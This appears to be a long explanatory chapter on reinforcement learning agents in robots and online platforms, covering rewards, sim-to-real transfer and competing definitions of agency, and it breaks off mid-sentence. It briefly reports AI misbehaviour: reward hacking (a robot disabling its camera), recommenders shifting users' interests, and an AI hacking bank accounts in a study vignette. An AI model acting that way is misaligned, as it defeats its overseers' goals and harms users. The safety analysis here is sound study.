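# Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Physical World and on Online Platforms

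## What is a reinforcement learning agent, and what changes outside a simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The program acts, the result receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high scores become more frequent. Unlike a program trained on labelled photographs, it isn't shown the right answers. Games made the method famous. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, trace its use from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, through AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that hold plasma in fusion research. Related methods now train walking robots, tune online services and teach language models to operate computers.

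An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them in pursuit of a goal. Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents, but a robot that carries goods around a warehouse is a clear example.

### Observation, action, reward

Suppose a wheeled robot fetches bins from shelves and brings them to a packing station. Ten times a second, it receives an observation consisting of a camera image, its wheel speeds and its battery charge. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, outputs a speed for each wheel. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. The environment is everything that the robot's actions affect and its observations come from, here the floor, the shelves, the bins, the other robots and the people walking about. The robot rolls a few centimetres, the environment changes, and the robot receives its next observation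 along with a reward, such as +1 when a bin reaches the station, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose these reward values and can choose poor ones.

Control engineers use different terms for the same loop. They call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

A single reward is a poor guide to a single action. Turning into the right aisle earns nothing at the time, and the +1 comes a minute later. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards from time $t$ onwards and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

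$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

People step into aisles and wheels slip, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The quantity to maximise is the average, or expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid \pi\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ is the reward at the next, and $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdots \mid \pi\,]$ is the average over runs in which $\pi$ picks the actions.

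The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead rewards still count, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. In an example from Murphy, steps of 0.1 seconds and a $\gamma$ of 0.95 give a horizon of about two seconds. That would be far too short for the warehouse robot. A delivery one minute away is 600 steps away, and $0.95^{600}$ is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, so the +1 reward would have practically no influence on the turn into the aisle. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the discounted reward would be about 0.55.

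A value function estimates the return still to come from a given situation. One classic way to learn it, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate a little towards the one that follows it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The symbol $s$ stands for the current situation, $s'$ for the next one and $\eta$ for a small step size. Suppose the entrance to an aisle has an estimate of 0.50 and the robot moves, without reward, to a spot with an estimate of 0.60. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the entrance's estimate rises to about 0.51. Over many trips, the value of a delivery spreads backwards along the route. A related function, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Many robot systems train two networks together, an "actor" (the policy) and a "critic" (the value estimate that guides it).

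A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find a shortcut that it had underrated. It needs to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. In the simplest method, the robot picks a random action with some small probability. With a probability of 0.1 and ten actions a second, it issues a random wheel command about once a second, which is fine in a simulator but risky in an aisle with people in it.

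Algorithms also differ in whose actions they can learn from. On-policy methods use only data from the current policy and discard it after an update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice for training in simulators, is on-policy. Off-policy methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can use data from an older or different policy, including recordings of a human driver. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports that reusing old data often cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of ten. This reduction matters most when collecting each sample takes time on a real robot.

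### Four arrangements of training and use

The same algorithm carries different risks depending on where its data come from and whether the policy keeps changing while in use. Most systems use one of four arrangements.

Many robots run policies that were trained in simulation and then frozen, meaning they no longer change during use. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid walking in 15 minutes on one graphics processor and then ran policies on two models of real humanoid robot. An advantage of freezing a policy is that the robot runs exactly what the engineers tested. But a frozen policy cannot adapt to changes such as a worn wheel, and it inherits every error in the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulator and reality that makes such a policy perform worse, and methods for overcoming it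 form their own research field. In practice, engineers repeatedly test the policy on hardware, correct what the simulator got wrong, and train again from the start.

Other teams train in simulation and then tune on the real system. In more than 100 training runs, As and colleagues did this on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. Simply continuing the training on hardware can ruin a working policy, because the critic's estimates fit simulated physics. The policy shifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates, which leads the robot into situations where the estimates are even worse.

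A third option is offline reinforcement learning, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) defines as learning from a fixed set of recorded steps with no further exploration. Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, applied it at Amazon to the machines that label packages before they go onto conveyor belts. The policy learned from 65,088 historical samples and decides every 15 minutes how much to slow each machine. Its estimated long-run score was 23% better than that of the existing control, but its estimated immediate reward was 114% worse, which the team attributes to the policy's focus on long-term results. Both figures come from models fitted to old data, and nobody had run the policy on a live line. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a further problem with learning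 from logs. Value estimates can be too high for actions that the data never contained, which pushes the policy towards those actions. For example, if no warehouse robot in the logs took a corner at full speed, the logs contain no crashes that would correct an overestimate of that action's value.

Finally, a system can learn continually while in use. Cursor Tab, a service that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Behdin and colleagues report that its makers collect new reactions and release an updated policy every 1.5 to 2 hours. The researchers want more systems to work this way wherever a reward signal remains available after launch, because the agent's own actions change its environment (a recommender shifts its users' tastes), outside conditions drift, operators revise their goals, and situations arise that training did not cover. They grant that some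 problems, such as checkers, which a program has solved, need no further learning. A drawback of continual learning is that the policy in use may no longer be the one that passed testing.

Real projects mix these categories. Teams commonly train a first policy on the old controller's logs, run it unchanged for a while, and then train its successor on the new logs.

### What a simulator provides

A simulator's user controls everything in it. After a crash, one command returns the robot, the bin and the battery charge to their starting states. In the physical world, someone has to do this by hand. A simulated crash also does no damage, whereas Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that almost all physical systems can damage themselves or their surroundings. Often there is only one copy of the system, so it can't simply be swapped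 for another.

A simulator also stores the exact position and speed of every object, because it computed them, but the warehouse robot's camera cannot see behind a shelf. A simulated reward can be exact too, since the program only has to check the bin's coordinates. In a real warehouse, a sensor or person has to recognise a delivery and can get it wrong.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, removed these conveniences to measure how much they help. Their simulated three-fingered hand had to move a loose object to a target position. With the object's true position, a programmed reward and resets, learning took about 200,000 samples. Without resets it took 500,000. When camera images replaced the true position, the hand needed 800,000 samples with resets and never reached the required accuracy without them. The 500,000 figure understates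 the difficulty of learning without resets, because the object spent much of that training near its target and the resulting policies did poorly when a test began somewhere else.

Replacing the exact reward can introduce new errors. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After training in simulation on a learned reward that scores images, it opened the upper drawer by mistake in 37.5% of real trials, up from 22.5% before that training. With 40 trials per policy, the increase could be due to chance, but a replicated study in the same paper found a statistically clear difference in wrong-drawer openings between training on the learned reward and training on a reward for completing the task.

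### The arithmetic of time

A real robot cannot practise faster than real time. At ten actions a second, a million steps take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and a billion take about 3.2 years, even without breaks for charging or repairs. Resets add more time. For their four-legged robot, As and colleagues used episodes (single attempts, from start to reset) of 1,000 steps, so a million steps would involve a thousand resets. If each reset takes half a minute, that adds about eight hours.

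In simulation, engineers run many copies of the robot at once, and they ran 8,192 copies of the same four-legged robot. Even if each copy took only ten steps a second, no faster than a real robot, together they would finish a billion steps in about 3.4 hours.

Simulated copies can run much faster than that, and training times keep getting shorter. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, trained a humanoid to walk over rough ground in 46 seconds on four data-centre processors, not counting start-up and compilation, which take between 20 seconds and three minutes. Much of the training used a learned model of the robot's dynamics, which produces steps about 65 times faster than the simulator does. So far these policies have run only in simulation, which would put them at level 0 on the scale of real-world success in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and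 colleagues, 2024). The top level, 5, is for commercial products.

Walking also takes less training than some other tasks. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) trained a humanoid policy to pick up and carry objects, which took about 140 hours on one processor with 4,096 copies running in parallel.

Collecting data takes far longer on slow systems. A controller that decides every 15 minutes, like the one for Amazon's labelling machines, would need more than 28 years to make a million decisions. Without a good simulator of the line, logs are the only large source of data.

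### The nine challenges

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew up the standard list of these difficulties in 2019, when reinforcement learning had beaten champions at games and had made little headway in industry. They named nine:

1. learning from fixed logs that another controller produced;
2. learning on the real system from few samples;
3. handling many continuous measurements and controls at once;
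4. respecting safety limits that the system should never, or almost never, break;
5. acting when sensors show only part of the situation, or when the system itself changes, as a pump does when it wears;
6. working with rewards that nobody has fully specified, or that mix several aims;
7. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system;
8. computing each action within the control cycle;
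9. coping with long or unknown delays in motors, sensors or rewards.

In a follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built every challenge on the list except explanation into simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and walking. They then trained two of the best algorithms of the day on these tasks. When they combined several challenges, both algorithms failed quickly, even at mild settings. Because the challenges were simulated too, the result concerns those algorithms more than any particular machine.

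Part of the list is out of date. The 2019 paper described good simulators as rare, but that is no longer true for legged robots. Tang and colleagues found several companies using reinforcement learning in their four-legged robots. Simulators still do badly on tasks with a lot of contact or complicated visual scenes, according to As and colleagues.

### Four ways to go wrong

The nine challenges mostly concern whether learning works at all. An earlier paper had asked what happens when it works and still does harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents by their cause, with an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. One of their five problems was how to supervise a system when checking its work properly is too expensive to do often. The other four are kinds of accident:

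- Harmful exploration: an action that the agent tries in order to learn does damage, as when the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Reward hacking: the agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own camera.
- Side effects: the agent damages something that its reward leaves out, such as a vase on the quickest route across the room.
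- Conditions that differ from training: the agent applies what it learned to a situation where it no longer holds, as when it uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office.

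## Which systems count as agents?

A cleaning robot is clearly an agent, but other products of reinforcement learning are harder to classify. A recommender doesn't physically touch anything, and a walking robot with a frozen policy doesn't learn from its falls, yet engineers call both of them agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) catalogued 67 systems available at the end of 2024 but reported that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted.

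The definition of an agent matters for safety work. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a formal test because a system that competently pursues a goal can behave pathologically in conditions its designers did not foresee. An engineer who mistakes such a system for a passive tool won't look for that behaviour.

### Anything that perceives and acts

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat is an agent by this definition because it senses the temperature and switches a heater on and off, and so is almost any device whose output depends on its input.

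This broad definition is convenient for a textbook because one framework covers everything from a switch to a person, and nobody has to attribute beliefs to a machine. It does little to sort systems, so Russell and Norvig use further terms for that. In a later edition, quoted in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), they write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that standard, a thermostat is an agent with almost no autonomy.

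Some researchers would prefer a stricter definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) excludes simple classifiers and static expert systems, the latter because they give predefined responses and never learn. Reinforcement learning systems seem to meet a learning requirement, though a robot that stopped learning before it left the laboratory might not.

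### Where the agent stops

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if it is part of the same machine. The warehouse robot's motors, battery and wheels are therefore part of the environment. The calculation of the reward is too, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

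An engineer can use the rule to determine where an agent ends, but not to establish that there is an agent, because the engineer could draw the same boundary around a thermostat's switch.

### Four conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a stricter account in 2009, with living things as well as machines in mind. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate it as four conditions:

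- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings qualifies, and a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not.
- It has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with the environment.
- It adapts, steering what happens to it in light of those goals.

The 2009 paper had three conditions, with adaptation and goals combined in one.

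*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes the account stricter by taking the goal condition to mean that a system determines its own goals. This would rule out every robot whose engineers wrote its reward. The paper also raises a regress, because if an outside agent has to mark off the system from its surroundings, another has to mark off that agent too. Unlike a robot, whose casing is made in a factory, a living cell marks itself off by building its own membrane.

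Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, avoid the problem by defining "functional agency", which requires freedom to choose means but not ends. A system has it if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, raise a more basic doubt, because philosophers commonly explain an action by the beliefs and desires behind it, and nobody has shown that AI systems have any. Most definitions that engineers use don't require beliefs or desires, and I think this omission matters little for predicting what a machine will do.

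### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues' own proposal is that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

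$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenters change $q$ to 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. Making the ice so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25 has the same effect.

The mouse has to be able to find out that the conditions have changed, for instance through repeated trials. Changing them for a single trial, after its habits have settled, would not show whether the mouse is an agent.

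Further interventions show what the mouse is trying to get. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Comparisons like these also distinguish agents from objects that suit a purpose by chance. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size doesn't change when someone widens the pipe.

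Whether a machine passes the test can depend on whether the process that produced it is included. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat by itself as an agent. If its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. In reinforcement learning, the training process is also an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

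There are serious objections to the test, which requires a model that separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define a mechanism, so two versions of essentially the same causal model can give opposite answers. It adds that the algorithm is theoretical and cannot be used in practice.

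The number of agents identified also depends on how detailed the model is. In a detailed model of an actor-critic system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, the actor and the critic, each with its own objective. In a coarser model, they find only one. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent looks reasonable but leads to the false conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence its reward.

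### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues generalise this difficulty. They argue that determining whether a system is an agent requires a frame of reference, because determining whether it meets each of the four conditions requires one.

An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. A person holding a stick can count as one system or two. For a program that learns with a neural network, the agent might be the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can change with the choice. Kenton and colleagues concede that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the modeller includes.

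Goals are a worse criterion, because any behaviour fits some goal. An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as aiming for 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. To rule out such readings, the observer needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion to speak of goals where doing so is useful.

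A policy that brakes when it sees a person and otherwise drives on is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if adapting means responding differently to the same input.

Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical so far, with no formal proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. But even if they are right, much of the question can still be answered. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both statements are true and measurable. Likewise, once someone specifies a boundary and a kind of adaptation, an experiment can show whether the system adapts in that way.

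Their word for these commitments, "arbitrary", also seems too strong, because the purpose of the question usually determines much of the frame. An operator who wants to know whether a robot will compensate for a worn wheel has to draw the boundary around the robot as it runs, since the engineers who trained it aren't there to help. Someone predicting how next month's version will behave has to include the training within the boundary.

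Goals remain the hardest condition to settle, and recordings of normal operation are not enough. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that outward behaviour can mislead us about what happens inside a system, and recommends examining the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Interventions like those on the mouse also help, because they rule out goals that fit the behaviour only under the original conditions.

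### Agency by degrees

Another response is to give up on a yes-or-no answer. Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a measurable objective.
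- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions over a long horizon.

A person compiling a literature review with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic to compile one. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but still lack agency in Chan and colleagues' sense, because they affect only the product they are making.

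Casper and colleagues used the same four characteristics to decide what belonged in their index, but they also required systems to be able to take on a diverse range of open-ended tasks. This requirement excluded tools that only propose fixes for reported software problems, and it would exclude a controller for a cooling plant, however much machinery it ran. Three-quarters of the systems in the index specialise in software engineering or computer use, so it is a poor guide to how many reinforcement learning systems operate in industry.

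Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and derived four dimensions from them, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to goals the system generates itself, and generality ranges from one task to every human cognitive task.

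Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is. A system that can only observe is rated E.0 in every environment. For other systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three strengths of impact (constrained, intermediate and comprehensive) and three kinds of environment (simulated, mediated and physical). Constrained impact in a simulated environment is rated E.1, and each step up on either scale adds one level, so comprehensive impact in a physical environment is rated E.5.

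The middle kind of environment is "mediated", meaning that a system influences the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it, as a chatbot does when it gives advice. A program that transfers money or deletes a database is not in a mediated environment, because no person stands in between, or in a physical one, because it handles no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools for operating software, at E.3 because they consider that it works mainly through people but can also act more directly. Under the same scheme, a thermostat that warms one room is also at E.3, as a constrained system in a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels as rough heuristics and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which look like necessary additions for software agents.

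The scheme does account for a policy's move from simulation to the physical world. A system that can do more than observe is graded two levels higher in the physical world than in simulation, so a walking policy is rated more consequential once it runs on a real robot, even though its weights are unchanged.

Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy is part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a separate design decision. The paper describes one computer-use agent, with the same model and tools, at five levels of autonomy, from one where the user directs all the work to one where the user only observes. On this view, if developers make the agent ask permission before every click, it becomes less autonomous but is still an agent.

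### Six systems compared

The differences are easier to see with specific machines:

- a thermostat;
- a controller that sets the pumps and fans of a large cooling plant, with a policy from reinforcement learning that stays fixed between updates;
- a walking robot with a frozen policy and no memory;
- a one-step recommender, which shows whatever item is most likely to earn a click now;
- a long-run recommender, whose reward is engagement over weeks;
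- a computer-use agent, which receives a goal in words and then clicks and types until it finishes.

All six are agents under Russell and Norvig's definition. The other accounts divide them:

| System | Barandiaran's conditions: the most disputable one | Causal test: running system alone | Causal test: with its design or training | Chan and colleagues' characteristics | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
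| Thermostat | Adaptation: one fixed rule | No | Yes | Direct, goal-directed | E.3 |
| Cooling controller | Boundary: program, or program and pumps | No | Yes | All four, in one narrow task | E.3 or E.4 |
| Walking robot | Adaptation: fixed weights | No | Yes | All but long-term planning | E.3 |
| One-step recommender | Goal: an aim, or just a prediction | No | Yes, for the next click | All but long-term planning | E.2 |
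| Long-run recommender | Boundary: model, or model and retraining | No | Yes, for later behaviour too | All four | E.2 or E.3 |
| Computer-use agent | Source of action: a user starts each task | Yes, if it learns of the change | Yes | All four, strongly | E.3 |

Kenton and colleagues classified the thermostat and the frozen policy. The computer-use agent's grade is the one Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other entries come from applying the definitions, and some are debatable.

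The accounts disagree about the thermostat because Russell and Norvig's definition concerns what a system does, while the causal test concerns what it would do if its actions had different effects. The causal test also puts the walking robot in the same class as the thermostat, which seems odd given how much computation went into the robot's gait. Underspecification distinguishes the two, because an engineer wrote the thermostat's rule and nobody wrote the robot's leg movements.

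The two recommenders may run on identical hardware and show similar pages, but they differ in the horizon of the reward. The one-step recommender has a discount factor of zero, so a change in the user's tastes next month has no effect on its training. How directly either one acts is debatable. Chan and colleagues would call the impact direct because no employee approves each recommendation, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call the environment mediated because the effects pass through the user's own choices.

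Only the computer-use agent passes the causal test as it runs. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans are easy to classify because one can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. One can also tell a language model this. If the instructions state that the "archive" button now deletes files, a competent agent will avoid the button, although its weights are as fixed as the robot's.

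### Is a frozen policy still a reinforcement learning agent?

In everyday usage, a system with a frozen policy still counts as a reinforcement-learning agent. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), for example, evaluates simulated running robots with frozen policies and calls them reinforcement-learning agents throughout.

There is a formal basis for this habit. For Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, an agent is any function from a history of actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. A real machine cannot store an unlimited history, so it keeps a summary, the agent state $s_t$, and updates it at each step:

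$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, $a_t$ the action, $u$ the update rule and $\pi$ the policy. The state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as its memory and network weights. In a system that keeps learning while it runs, $u$ alters the weights. If the weights are frozen, $u$ alters only the memory, or just replaces the old observation with the new one. Both kinds of system are agents, since freezing the weights only restricts what $u$ can change.

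Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, instead distinguishes an agent, which generates its course of action at runtime from a goal, from a program that executes an existing policy, such as one that keeps a cluster of servers in a prescribed state. Foster admits that learning systems complicate this distinction, because reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that no designer anticipated. A language model is also a fixed function once training ends, so fixed weights can't be the criterion. Foster's criterion is whether the system can take a goal in ordinary language and work out steps that nobody listed in advance. The computer-use agent can do this, but the walking robot cannot.

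*Physical AI* (2026) offers a less demanding standard for robots. It defines a physical agent by its goal, its body and its use of feedback from physical effects to adjust what it does next. A robot that stumbles and moves its foot to recover meets that definition, whether or not it is still learning.

Memory makes it even harder to decide which systems count as agents. Miehling and colleagues distinguish adaptation that changes a system's parameters from adaptation to context, which doesn't change them. A walking policy that receives the last few seconds of its own motion as input may be able to compensate for a weak motor, so a frozen policy with memory can pass part of the causal test that a memoryless one fails.

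The walking policy is most accurately described as a product of reinforcement learning that acts to achieve what its training rewarded but can no longer adjust its behaviour when the consequences change. Calling it an agent is harmless as long as nobody infers that it is still learning.

### The model, or the whole platform?

A recommender raises the boundary problem on a larger scale. The agent could include any of the model that picks items, the software that logs clicks, the pipeline that retrains the model on those logs, and the employees who choose the reward and decide what to release.

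The choice can reverse a conclusion about safety. Researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. A causal diagram appeared to confirm that this was safe. Kenton and colleagues asked where the user model came from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, as is common, then a change in how people react to recommendations changes the user model, and through it the policy. On that reading, the recommender adapts to its own influence on people through a path that the diagram left out.

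Even the one-step recommender may behave as if it were optimizing over a longer period than its reward covers. Chan and colleagues cite work by Krueger and others showing that simple predictive algorithms can, under some training procedures, shift users' interests instead of getting better at prediction. Someone who examined only the model between updates would miss this.

That is a good reason to include automatic retraining. Including the staff is less helpful. A company will change its recommender after a new law or a fall in revenue, so a platform that includes its staff easily passes the causal test. But it would pass with almost any software, because the employees themselves pass. One way to find out what the software contributes is to hold the employees' decisions fixed, let the retraining run, and check whether recommendations change when users start reacting differently. If they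 do, the model and its retraining pipeline together form the adaptive unit.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also makes agency depend on people, in this case through authorisation. It holds that an assistant's behaviour must remain answerable to a mandate, and that a capable system can lose agency by acting outside what it was authorised to do. This is a sensible design aim but an awkward definition for safety research, because a system that exceeded its permissions would stop counting as an agent just when its behaviour needed investigating.

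Where the boundary lies also affects whom people blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In a follow-up where the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. When the story also included the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal and the user less so, while the AI's rating did not fall. When the story split the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants assigned the larger role to the agentic component.

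These are laypeople's intuitions about invented stories, and they don't settle who should be held responsible for the damage. Chan and colleagues argue that calling a system an agent doesn't shift moral responsibility onto it, since a company can be responsible for its software just as employers can be liable for harm their employees cause.

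## How do policies learned in simulation run real machines?

Most walking robots run frozen policies trained entirely in a simulator. When such a policy works on the hardware with no further training, engineers call the transfer zero-shot.

A simulator approximates physics with equations, so it always differs from the machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the difference between the two environments from the difference in how well a policy does in them. They call the second one the performance gap:

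$$G(\pi) = |\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,|$$

Here $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ are the policy's expected returns in simulation and in reality. The distinction matters because an inaccurate simulator can still produce a good policy, provided the policy tolerates the errors. Engineers need a high $J_{\text{real}}$ as well as a small gap, because a policy that makes the robot fall over immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap near zero.

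Training tends to amplify the effects of simulator errors because it favors any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the simulated physics. If simulated feet grip slightly too well, the gait with the highest return may depend on that extra grip.

*Physical AI* sorts the errors into four kinds:

- Dynamics: the simulator has a wrong value for something like friction, or leaves out a mechanism altogether.
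- Observation: real sensors report something different, such as missing depth readings on shiny surfaces.
- Distribution: the robot encounters objects, tasks or starting positions that training did not cover.
- Objective: the simulator counts something as success that isn't, such as a part that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture.

Each needs its own remedy. Varying the friction in training does nothing about a faulty test of success.

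### Measuring the machine

The most direct remedy is system identification. Engineers record how the real machine responds to known commands and adjust the simulator until it responds the same way. They match masses and friction, as well as delays and how often the controller runs.

One way to check the result is to take the actions $a_t$ from a real run, replay them in the simulator and compare the states:

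$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \rVert^2$$

If the real knee motor responds late and the simulated one doesn't, the simulated knee moves ahead of the real one on every swing and $\mathcal{E}$ rises. Engineers can detect this mismatch without running a new policy on the robot.

Adjusting a simulator's parameters can't fix some errors. For example, a simulator that treats every part as rigid can't represent a leg that bends. Engineers can instead train a second model on real data to predict the simulator's error, and add the correction at each step. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones and for soft robot arms.

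Simulators rarely model battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. A robot working near its limits may therefore have less torque available than its policy had in training.

### Randomizing what nobody can measure

Domain randomization trains one policy on many versions of the simulator. Let $\xi$ be a list of physical parameters, such as friction, masses and motor delay, and let $p(\xi)$ be the range of values from which the simulator draws. Training then maximizes the average return over all of them:

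$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid \pi, \xi\,\big]\Big]$$

Suppose floors come in three equally likely kinds: slippery, medium and grippy. A fast gait earns a reward of 10 on medium floors and 2 on the others, while a cautious gait earns 7 everywhere. Training on medium floors alone selects the fast gait. Training on all three selects the cautious one, because the fast gait averages only 4.7. If the real floor is medium, the robot trained on all three earns 3 less than it would have with the fast gait.

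A policy can also perform well on average but fail badly in rare cases. The gait with the best average performance may still make a robot fall on one floor in fifty. Adversarial training addresses this by training a second agent to push the robot in whatever way is most likely to topple it.

The randomization ranges are often modest. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid, delays each simulated action by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds and adds random errors of about two degrees to the joint angles. The number of randomized simulations also matters. On As and colleagues' four-legged robot, policies trained in 8,192 of them transferred better than policies trained in 128.

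All of these variants share the approximations that the simulator's programmers chose. Changing a foot's friction, for example, does not change how the program calculates contact. *PolySim* (2025) therefore trained policies in several simulators at once, and one of those policies ran without further training on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot common in research.

### A teacher with more information

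Engineers use the term "privileged information" for data that is available in training but not on the robot. For example, the simulator stores the friction under a robot's foot, which a real robot cannot measure before slipping.

Many teams use it in two stages. They first train a teacher policy $\pi_T$ by reinforcement learning, giving it the robot's observations $o_t$ plus the privileged information $z_t$. Then they train a student $\pi_S$, which receives only the last $k+1$ observations, to imitate the teacher's actions. In a common form, the student's training minimizes

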